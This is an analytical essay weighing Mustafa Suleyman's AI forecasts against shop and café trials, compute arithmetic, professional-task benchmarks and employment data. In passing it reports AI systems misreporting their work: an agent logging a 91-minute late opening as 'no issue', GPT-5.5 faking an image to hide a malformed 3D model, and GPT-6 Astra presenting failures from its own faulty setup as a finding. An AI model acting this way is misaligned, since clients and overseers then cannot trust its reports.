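A more worrying problem was that Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna acted, and it did so only after Andon Labs had told it to search its memory for the policy. In 2023, Suleyman had listed memory among the things an AI would need. A newer model didn't solve the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

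### Who was really running it?

Petersson says his company's shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). But a clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave customers alone. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is actually an electrical cover built into the floor. He still called Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible about time off.

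Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. This may well be accurate, but counting decisions understates the role of the humans, who seem to handle the few that could lead to a lawsuit. Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the workers. When Luna recommended dismissing the employee who had been late, people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. etailment reports that they have also stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

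This failure is only partial evidence about Suleyman's test, because a physical shop is a harder place to make money quickly. Its sales depend on who walks past, and it pays rent every month, whereas an online shop can sell to a whole country and doesn't need a clerk on duty. Andon Labs also isn't trying very hard to make a profit. The founders told Observer that they want to learn what the AI can handle, and Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in tests. So an AI could fail at Andon Market and still do better on Amazon. But it would still have to choose stock, set prices and remember its own decisions, all of which Luna got wrong.

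### A café, and a claim of success

Andon Labs has repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. According to Fortune's 2026 account, Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Distill Intelligence puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) before costs, although PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests a success.

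Stock was again a problem. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) noted that in its first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

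By September 2026, Andon Labs was running its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations on a platform called Pion. The company acknowledged that its agents still make mistakes and that the businesses on Pion are losing money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT on the platform's launch. In Project Vend, by contrast, loss-making weeks had nearly disappeared nine months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the two results reflect different costs, since a vending machine can make a profit on every drink and still not cover its AI bill.

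Diamandis claims that Truth Terminal, the agent that promoted a meme coin, has already passed the test, but this is questionable even under the 2026 wording. Its million was the market value of its holdings, which may have been worth much less in cash because selling a large amount of such a coin can push the price down. A convincing claim would need bank records or audited accounts, plus a log of all human help, and Diamandis's account falls far short of that.

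### From a loss to $1 million by the end of 2027

If the 2023 deadline was for passing the test, none of these trials came close to meeting it. In mid-2025 the publicly known AI shopkeeper was losing money running a shop out of a fridge. Suleyman did better on the looser version, in which AI creates and sells products by itself. By December 2025, about six months late, Clothius was designing merchandise and selling much of it at a profit. But people still had to approve the business's purchases, so he was still wrong about "autonomously".

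Andon Market took in about $4,000 a month. An online shop that kept half its revenue after paying for goods would need to sell 75 times as much, or $300,000 a month, to gain $900,000 in six months, and that leaves out advertising, returns and AI fees. Dropping the time limit would make the task somewhat easier, but an agent that started in October 2026 and had until December 2027 would still need to grow its money by about 18% a month for 14 months.

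In Suleyman's favour, Project Vend improved a lot in under a year, and there is more than a year left. Pion could also let many more people try, although it still has a waiting list. With enough attempts, one agent might well find a hit product by luck and reach $1 million in time, especially if a person blocks bad orders such as the eggs. An agent that could do it repeatedly, with its own access to money and nobody checking its orders, would be a much bigger change from the shops of 2026, which can't yet cover their own costs.

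## AGI in two to five hardware generations, and the compute argument behind it

Suleyman gave his fullest forecast of AGI in December 2024, when Nilay Patel, host of Decoder, asked him whether AGI was possible on current hardware. Suleyman didn't think so, at least not on the GB200, Nvidia's newest AI chip at the time. According to The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes*, he called AGI "plausible at some point in the next two to five generations" of chips, each taking 18 to 24 months. He guessed it would take five to seven years, but allowed that five generations could take up to ten.

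Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently claimed on Reddit that current hardware was enough for AGI. He and Suleyman disagreed less than it appears, because Patel counted anything within one or two generations as current hardware, and Suleyman's range starts at two. They also meant different things by AGI. Altman was by then predicting that it would arrive soon and "matter much less" than people thought, whereas Suleyman meant a system that could learn physical labour as well as office work, and much of his doubt came from robotics.

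Some coverage made Suleyman sound bolder than he was. He had said "I don't want to say" that he thought there was a high probability that AGI was two years away. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* left out "I don't want to say" and quoted him as thinking the probability was high.

Suleyman never put a probability on these claims, and he told Patel that the uncertainty was too high for "categorical declarations". His caution is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. If there is no AGI by the end of 2034, he can fairly reply that he only called it plausible. His claim about the GB200 is easier to check, because an AGI trained on those chips would refute it.

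### Counting the generations

Counting from December 2024, the dates come out like this:

| | At 18 months a generation | At 24 months a generation |
|---|---|---|
| Two generations | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| Five generations | June 2032 | December 2034 |

The full range covers seven years, from December 2027 to December 2034. Suleyman's estimate of five to seven years narrows this to between December 2029 and December 2031, or about three to four generations at an average pace. He probably didn't work out the numbers very carefully. In the same answer, he said that AI could likely do most knowledge work in "five to 10 years", which might be later than AGI, even though by his definition an AGI would already do that work.

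Nvidia has kept to the slower schedule. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 8 April 2026) dates the A100 chip to 2020, the H100 to 2022 and the B200, the processor inside the GB200, to 2024. Suleyman expected the next design, Vera Rubin, during 2026, and HotHardware reported that Nvidia began shipping it in August. So one generation has arrived since the GB200, and the second is due in about 2028.

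Suleyman's essay also mentions the GB300, an upgraded GB200. If upgrades count as generations, the total is already two and the window for AGI has opened, but a generation would then last about a year rather than the 18 to 24 months he gives.

It also takes time to install new chips and train a model on them. In June 2026, 18 months after the forecast, Suleyman still measured Microsoft's own chip, the Maia 200, against the GB200 in his second interview with Decoder. A model trained on the second generation after the GB200 might therefore not appear until 2029, close to the start of his five-to-seven-year range.

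He sounded more confident in November 2025, though his date had barely changed. Asked about AGI on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, he said human-level performance at most tasks "feels quite likely in the next five years", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025). Five years from then is November 2030, near the middle of his earlier range.

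The target had changed and was now easier to hit. He said "most" tasks, explicitly not all knowledge tasks, and gave examples such as project manager and marketing person. When the host asked him to imagine a kitchen in 2040, he wavered between a robotic arm on the counter and a humanoid robot, and worried about a humanoid handling hot things around children. That picture is quite modest, given that his 2024 forecast implied AI would have been capable of physical labour for about nine years by then.

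### Why he thinks progress won't stall

Suleyman's main reason for optimism is that the computing power behind AI keeps growing. In the April essay, Suleyman measured this in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. He put it at 10¹⁴ operations for early systems around 2010 and more than 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. That is a trillion-fold increase in 15 years, or about 6.3 times a year on average. (The MIT Technology Review version, which the blog post *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) reproduces, has the "amount of training data" growing a trillion-fold, but this must be a slip because the figures count operations.)

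He explains the growth by comparing a data centre to an office full of people with calculators. The office can get more done in three ways.

Individual chips can get faster. The A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second, the H100 989 trillion and the B200 2,250 trillion, about a sevenfold increase in four years.

Data can now reach processors faster. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so a faster processor helps little without faster memory. The speed at which data moves in and out of memory rose about fourfold over the same period. Suleyman concedes that memory has lagged behind but thinks it has improved enough to keep progress from stalling. Engineers have also found that they can store numbers in eight or even four bits instead of 32 without losing much accuracy, so there is less data to move.

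Finally, developers can use more chips and get them to work together. The image-recognition model AlexNet was trained on two chips in 2012. Inflection AI had a cluster of 3,500 in 2023, and Suleyman wrote that clusters of hundreds of thousands were now normal.

Training compute has grown much more from adding chips than from making them faster. At 6.3 times a year, it grows about 1,600-fold in four years, and faster chips contributed a factor of seven. This makes the chip generation an odd unit for forecasting AGI. If each generation is about 2.7 times faster than the last, which was the average over that period, a chip would be between 7 and 140 times faster after two to five generations. The rest of the growth has to come mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer, so total compute depends at least as much on budgets as on Nvidia's release schedule.

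Adding chips also brings diminishing returns, as some of Suleyman's own figures show. Training BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, took 167 minutes on eight chips in 2020 and 5.5 minutes on eight H100s in 2023, a 30-fold improvement. Engineers then used 256 H100s, 32 times as many, and finished about 16.5 times faster, so they lost roughly half the benefit to coordination. Eight GB200s took 3.4 minutes in early tests, only 1.6 times faster than eight H100s. Larger models probably make better use of new chips, but the 30-fold improvement from 2020 to 2023 looks unusually fast.

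### Another thousandfold by the end of 2028

Suleyman predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. He expects this to produce near-human-level agents that can write code for projects lasting months, negotiate contracts and manage logistics. An AI with those skills would have a good chance of running the online shop in his modern Turing test.

Whether the figure is realistic depends on what "effective compute" means. Earlier in the essay he defines it as the number of calculations a computer actually performs during training. On that definition, training compute would have to grow about 13-fold a year, twice as fast as its average since 2010, and he gives no reason to expect this. The term more often means computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. He presumably meant that here, since he discusses algorithms just before the forecast.

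There were about 2.7 years left until the end of 2028 when the essay came out. Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year, a little below the historical average. Then the gain is

5^2.7 ≈ 77.

Now suppose better algorithms also let developers get the same performance with a third of the computing power each year. The combined gain is

(5 × 3)^2.7 ≈ 1,500.

So the forecast is reasonable, but only if we accept a high estimate of progress in algorithms. Suleyman cites research suggesting that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which works out at 2.8 times a year. The table shows the total gain by the end of 2028 for different rates:

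| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 5x a year | Compute grows 6.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42x | 77x | 144x |
| 1.5x | 130x | 230x | 430x |
| 2x | 270x | 500x | 940x |
| 2.8x (halving every eight months) | 700x | 1,280x | 2,400x |
| 3x | 820x | 1,500x | 2,800x |

With computing power growing fivefold, algorithms need to become about 2.6 times as efficient each year to reach the 1,000-fold increase Suleyman promised. If their efficiency only doubles each year, the total increase is half that.

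His estimate is also about matching old results more cheaply. A team that can reproduce last year's model for a third of the price may not have found a way to build a better one. Using the estimate to forecast frontier progress assumes the same improvements work equally well in much larger models, which they may not.

Suleyman's thousandfold figure is slightly cautious by his own numbers, though. If computing power kept growing 6.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold, the gain would be about 2,400-fold, so his figure allows for some slowdown. It sounds like an explosion only because he leaves out how fast both were already improving.

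Two weeks later on X, Suleyman (2026) made the coming growth sound even bigger, describing it as "1000x the existing 1,000,000,000,000x". The trillion covers only operations, while the thousand almost certainly includes better algorithms as well, so multiplying them mixes two measures. In operations alone, fivefold yearly growth would add a factor of 77.

### Equal gains at rising prices

More compute matters for AGI only if it keeps making models better. In June 2026, Suleyman told Decoder that there was "log-linear hill climbing across all modalities", meaning that it works the same way in text, images, audio and code. As a formula, this is

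*score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)*,

where *a* is a starting level and *b* is the number of points a model gains each time its compute goes up tenfold.

If *b* is 10 points, a developer who goes from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁷ gains 10 points by using 9 × 10²⁶ extra operations. Going on to 10²⁸ adds another 10 points but takes 9 × 10²⁷ extra operations. Each 10-point gain takes ten times as many extra operations as the one before.

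Suleyman wrote in April that AI "is not linear. It is exponential", but in June he said that progress looks "very, very linear and continuous". Both can be true, because exponential growth in compute produces a straight line in test scores. The line stays straight only while compute keeps multiplying at the same rate. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months if it grows fivefold a year, but more than three years if it only doubles each year.

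A thousandfold increase in effective compute therefore amounts to three steps. Suleyman expects the next three steps to bring AI level with humans on "many, many more tasks", as he thinks has just happened in coding. He may well be right, but this doesn't follow from the formula, which doesn't define a threshold for AGI. Nobody knows what score on which test would correspond to being as good as most people at most things.

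Tests also have a maximum score. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which Suleyman's team released in June, scored 97% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The next tenfold increase in compute can add at most three points to that score, so researchers have to switch to a harder test and start a new trend line.

A bigger problem is that good scores don't always mean good work. Suleyman was careful to say that his own model was roughly on par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 "at least on the benchmarks", and that Microsoft hadn't yet deployed it at scale. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) mentioned in April that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, despite rapid improvement elsewhere. Freelance projects are arguably a better guide to AGI than exams because a client has to be happy with the result.

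Models have improved since April, so that failure rate is probably out of date. MIT FutureTech also cites evidence from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that models sometimes go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. A low success rate in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out AGI by 2030. But sudden jumps also fit poorly with Suleyman's argument, since he says he is extrapolating a smooth trend.

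Patel raised a related objection in the June interview. He argued that it is easy to train a model to write code because a computer can check the code by running it. Legal work has no similar check, and a lawyer may learn that an argument was bad when a judge sends someone to jail. Suleyman replied that good code also depends on taste and commercial judgement, and that chatbots had reached human level at conversation even though no computer can mark a conversation right or wrong.

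The point about code is good, but Suleyman's evidence about conversation is weaker. He said that his AI assistant writes a better daily briefing than his chief of staff, and that millions of people use chatbots for emotional support. Patel objected that these are very different skills, and popularity doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a counsellor. People may use it because it's free and available at 3 a.m.

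### Power, chips, data and money

In the essay, Suleyman treats energy as the main constraint. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses 120 kilowatts, about as much as 100 homes. He thinks the falling cost of renewable energy, which he calls "another exponential", will help.

Clean energy prices are falling much more slowly than AI compute is growing. Suleyman writes that solar power has become nearly 100 times cheaper over fifty years and that battery prices have fallen by 97% over three decades. Those are declines of about 9% and 11% a year, while the compute for the largest models grows several-fold each year. Newer chips do more work with each unit of electricity, which closes part of the gap. Low energy prices also don't ensure that power lines are built in time.

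Still, the electricity needed up to 2028 looks achievable under the industry's plans. Suppose the biggest training run now uses 100,000 chips and its compute has to grow 77-fold. If the next generation of chips is 2.7 times faster, the developer needs about 2.9 million of them. At the rack's rate of 1.7 kilowatts per chip, they would use almost 5 gigawatts. With 200,000 chips today, the total would be nearly 10 gigawatts, the size of the $100 billion clusters that Suleyman says companies are starting to build.

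Compute growth is much harder to sustain after 2028, and those years matter most for his AGI forecast because his central range starts in December 2029. Three more years of growth at fivefold a year would require another 125 times as much compute by the end of 2031. Faster chips might supply a factor of four or so. The developer would then need about 28 times as many chips, and a cluster that used 5 gigawatts in 2028 would need roughly 135. Suleyman thinks it plausible that the whole industry will be adding 200 gigawatts a year by 2030. At that rate, a single cluster would take up two-thirds of a year's additions. If the price per chip stayed the same, a $100 billion cluster would grow to cost $2.8 trillion.

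Companies could train for longer or spread the work over more sites, but it's hard to see the trend continuing until 2031. If it slows, test scores will rise more slowly too, unless algorithms improve faster to make up for it. Suleyman's compute argument therefore supports the beginning of his range much better than the end, though AGI could still arrive in the later years.

Chips may run short before then. At the rack's rate of power use, manufacturers would have to make about 120 million chips to use an extra 200 gigawatts a year. Suleyman acknowledges that AI's demand for memory has already caused a global shortage and raised the price of new smartphones.

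Suleyman says less about data. The essay mentions a lack of data only briefly, as something sceptics bring up. But when he explained log-linear progress to Decoder, he said it depended on more data as well as more compute, and named the people who use AI products as one source. A company can't order more good data the way it orders chips. Suleyman's own team threw out a lot of low-quality material when it trained MAI-Thinking-1. It is also training a health model with patient records from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and could only get them through a long-term partnership. If every profession needs a deal like this, progress will be slower and more uneven than a single trend line suggests.

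### A couple more breakthroughs

In April, Suleyman wrote that the capabilities produced by growing compute "seem quite easy to predict". Two months later, Patel asked him on Decoder whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were the path to AGI or superintelligence. Suleyman replied, "I think we probably need a couple more big breakthroughs."

This is a significant concession, because we can't predict breakthroughs from growth in compute. Suleyman answered that he still expected no slowdown over the next few years. He thought three more orders of magnitude of compute would take AI "a very long way" in about three years, and that language models might fall short only after that, on the way to full superintelligence.

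Perhaps AGI needs only more compute, and the breakthroughs can come later. That reading fits most of the interview but is harder to reconcile with his 2024 definition of AGI as a general-purpose learning system. In 2026, he thought nobody had fully tested the ability to learn from scratch in an unfamiliar setting. If AGI requires that ability, it may need the breakthroughs too, and we can't predict when those will come by counting hardware generations.

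He did suggest one way around the problem, which is for a model to use existing databases and software instead of containing everything it needs. Connecting these pieces might "bootstrap" it to much better performance without a new kind of model. This seems plausible for looking up case law or running a calculation, but it is less obvious how it would help with a task nobody has built a tool for.

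Suleyman also said that for progress to compound, models would have to discover new knowledge and help improve themselves, for example by choosing which research ideas to test. An example of new knowledge came in November 2026, when AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem dating from 1859. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported several other results within the same ten days, including proofs about the difficulty of algebraic problems.

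TechRadar reports that a mathematician at Anthropic worked on the proof with an unreleased version of Claude, and that it still needed a lot of work before people could read it and the wider field could accept it. VentureBeat adds that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Even so, the proof is much better evidence of new knowledge than anything Suleyman could point to in June. But it doesn't answer Patel's question about law, because mathematics is the subject where computers can check answers most reliably.

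Suleyman doesn't seem to have given a new date for AGI since June 2026, although he said in an interview that month that superintelligence was close. On 6 October he shared an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would replace 5% of people at work within ten years, according to Punto Informatico's *Solo il 5% di noi perderà il lavoro per colpa dell'AI* (2026). That is surprisingly low for someone who expects AI to match humans at most tasks by 2030, unless he thinks employers will be very slow to use it. After the news about the Riemann hypothesis, he warned that the industry was "crossing a threshold", but again gave no date. Apart from his claim about professional work, his latest dated forecast of human-level AI appears to be the one from November 2025, which covers the period to November 2030.

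## Most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months

Suleyman made his forecast about office work in a video interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times. The newspaper published it on 11 February 2026, according to ARY News' *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months* (2026). He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then described white-collar work as sitting at a computer as a lawyer, accountant, project manager or marketing person, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. That puts the deadline between February and August 2027, so in December 2026 the forecast could still come true.

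His main example was programming. He said developers already used "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview, adds that engineers had moved on to reviewing code, debugging it and planning how systems fit together. So even the profession he thought was furthest along was still some way from "fully automated", because people were still checking the AI's work.

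Suleyman also had a commercial interest in the forecast. TechSpot reported that Microsoft expected what he called "professional-grade AGI" to win the company a large share of the business market.

### "I said tasks"

Some of the press turned this into a forecast about jobs. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) described AI automating "all white-collar work", and TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance on most* described it replacing "white-collar job roles".

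In a Decoder episode dated 8 June (Metacast, *Microsoft AI chief thinks superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, 2026), Nilay Patel read the original sentence back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still the timeline. "I said tasks," Suleyman answered, distinguishing tasks from jobs. He said that labour economists break a role into parts, such as sending an email, talking to a colleague or putting together a PowerPoint, and that AI can take over many of them without the role going away.

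Suleyman was right about the wording but less fair when he told Decoder that the distinction was "maybe too nuanced even for the Financial Times". The newspaper's own post promoting the interview, which TechSpot reproduced, refers to "most of the tasks" that professionals do.

Patel objected that Suleyman had named whole professions and never mentioned sub-tasks, and so was still predicting that the practice of law would look totally different within a year. This is a good objection, because fully automating most of what lawyers do would change their work enormously even if they all stayed employed. Suleyman replied that people would have more time for the parts that need judgement, but he didn't withdraw the deadline.

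He did change the size of the tasks. In February he meant most or all professional tasks, but in June he talked about work that is "quite rote" and "narrow administrative menial tasks". If a lawyer drafts one contract and sends 40 administrative emails in a day, an AI that handled only the emails would automate about 98% of the lawyer's tasks but none of the professional work. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, described Suleyman as the latest AI leader to walk back such comments, which seems right on this point.

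AI can also reduce the number of jobs without automating every task in them. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the hours that ten lawyers work. Four lawyers could then handle the same workload, and the firm would need 2.5 times as much work to keep all ten busy. Suleyman thinks extra work will appear, because people will try more ideas when each one costs less to carry out. Nadella also expects new and more demanding tasks to replace the old ones, according to The Decoder.

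Suleyman is gloomier about the long run. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 he feared AI would eventually displace workers, with serious economic consequences if governments didn't regulate it. He told Patel that automation would reach "tasks, jobs, roles" in the end, whether that took a few years or twenty.

### Three readings, and what would settle them

People can mean three different things when they argue about this forecast.

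| Reading | What would confirm it by August 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI *can* do most professional tasks | Experts who don't know who did the work judge a representative sample of tasks from the four professions, and find more than half of the AI's unaided work good enough to use |
| AI *does* most professional tasks | Records from ordinary companies show AI finishing more than half of these tasks without a person correcting or redoing them |
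| The jobs disappear | Payroll data show employment in these professions falling far behind comparable work, among experienced staff as well as new recruits |

"Human-level performance" fits the claim about what AI can do. But a task is "fully automated" only once someone has handed it over, so Suleyman's second sentence most naturally means that AI will do the work in ordinary business. He denies having predicted that the jobs will disappear.

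### Can AI do the tasks?

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, is probably the closest test of what Suleyman described. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers and accountants. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work, and other experts compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. In March 2026, it reported 83% for GPT-5.4. By this measure, AI could already do most professional tasks two months before Suleyman made his forecast.

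OpenAI designed the test and sells the models, so other evidence would be useful. OpenAI has built a harder version, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, beat its predecessor on GDPval v2 by 6.2 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain shows progress but doesn't measure how often a client could use the result.

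AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs from 240 real projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and $200, and the mean at 28.9 hours and about $633. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

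When the index came out, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all within eight months of the launch. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The best score has risen sixfold, but clients would still reject the agent's work on about five projects in six.

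The index isn't a close match for Suleyman's four professions. Many of its projects involve 3D design, architecture, video or audio, which accountants rarely work on, so it could understate how well AI would do an accountant's job. On the other hand, it leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with a client, which is a large part of many lawyers' jobs.

It also shows that scores depend on who grades the work. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' rate. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look, but AI agents are still bad at operating professional software.

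The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard.

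Epoch's result slightly understates what AI can do, because the researchers had removed a task it could already handle, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once AI masters it, AI will always look incapable on the tasks that remain.

Results in finance and law are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported at the start of November that the best model scored 12% on a benchmark covering finance, law and other fields such as chip design. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and Suleyman never claimed that AI would do the hardest professional work by 2027.

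In the later *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy when AI's impact will be concentrated in a few valuable ones. That may be a good reason to prefer GDPx for comparing the best models, but GDPval's wider selection is more useful for assessing a claim about *most* professional tasks.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Score |
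|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Match or beat a professional on a set task | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Epoch's own work | Meet the criteria for an employee's work | 65% of criteria, with no task up to standard (October 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Deliver a freelance project that a client would accept | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |
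| GDPx | Complete difficult tasks in 11 specialist fields | 12% (best model, early November 2026) |

The AutomationBench figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which put Fable 5.2 just behind at 51.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, so whether AI can do "most" of these workflows depends on the model.

### Why success on tasks doesn't add up to success on projects

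Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. If an AI succeeds at 83% of tasks and a project needs five of them to go right, it will finish the project

0.83⁵ ≈ 39%

of the time. With ten tasks, the figure falls to about 16%. This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody fixes them along the way, so it is only a rough guide. A good worker notices a mistake at step three and goes back.

This explanation is incomplete, because AI doesn't do worse on longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its success rate stays about the same or rises slightly as the human working time increases. AI can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A project seems to fail mainly because it includes something the AI is bad at, even if that part is short.

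Test-writers also do some of the work in advance by deciding what the task is, finding the right files and writing clear instructions. In an office, that may be the difficult part. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Because of the mistake in the setup, the report would have been wrong even if the later analysis had been flawless.

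Many marking schemes can hide this because they give partial credit. A legal brief that is 95% right but contains one invented case may be worse than no brief. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a legal benchmark that gives zero for any material factual error, such as an invented citation. IBTimes UK reported that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, though Astra's pass rate could still be low.

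### What companies are doing with it

An AI that fails often can still save time. Suppose a task takes an accountant an hour, checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, and the accountant has to redo the task from scratch 35% of the time. The average time is then

15 + 0.35 × 60 = 36 minutes,

a saving of 40%. If checking took 40 minutes instead, the average would be 61 minutes and the AI would save nothing. Companies may therefore get a lot out of AI without fully automating a single task, and survey figures on "AI use" don't show that AI is doing the work alone.

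Those figures are still fairly low. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok gave in August 2026. Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, the same as the year before. If AI were already doing most of the professional work in these companies, far more would presumably report an effect on profit.

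Programming is a better test, since Suleyman used it as his example. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code faster evidently didn't speed up the other work a release needs or increase demand for the software.

The early evidence from law and accounting was weaker still. Angelo cited a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on tasks like document review, with marginal productivity gains. He also cited METR's finding that AI made software developers about 20% slower. Both results predate the forecast, and the METR study used tools from early 2025, so neither is much of a guide to what companies could do by late 2026.

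Cost is another obstacle. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount each time and succeeded 15.8% of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, while freelancers charged $633 on average. Many projects probably cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the usable results. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 already costs too much for many tasks. Prices are falling, though, and IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional assignments at less than a third of the cost.

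### What has happened to jobs

The best-known employment evidence comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, whose "Canaries" study uses American payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The economists found no widespread displacement.

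This pattern fits Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs better than it fits mass unemployment. Companies often give junior staff the routine work, so they may hire fewer beginners when AI can do it, while keeping the people who check the results. That would be bad for beginners and eventually for employers too, because fewer people would gain the experience needed for senior roles. But the comparison can't prove that AI is the cause, since technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

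Announced job cuts are a weaker measure. The employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, Angelo reported. By about mid-May 2026, it had counted another 49,135 that year, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI Chief Mustafa Suleyman has a grim warning*. The pace had picked up, but 49,000 is about 0.03% of the American workforce. The counts also rely on the reasons employers give, and a company might blame AI to avoid admitting that it hired too many people, or not mention AI for fear of bad publicity.

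### How likely is it by August 2027?

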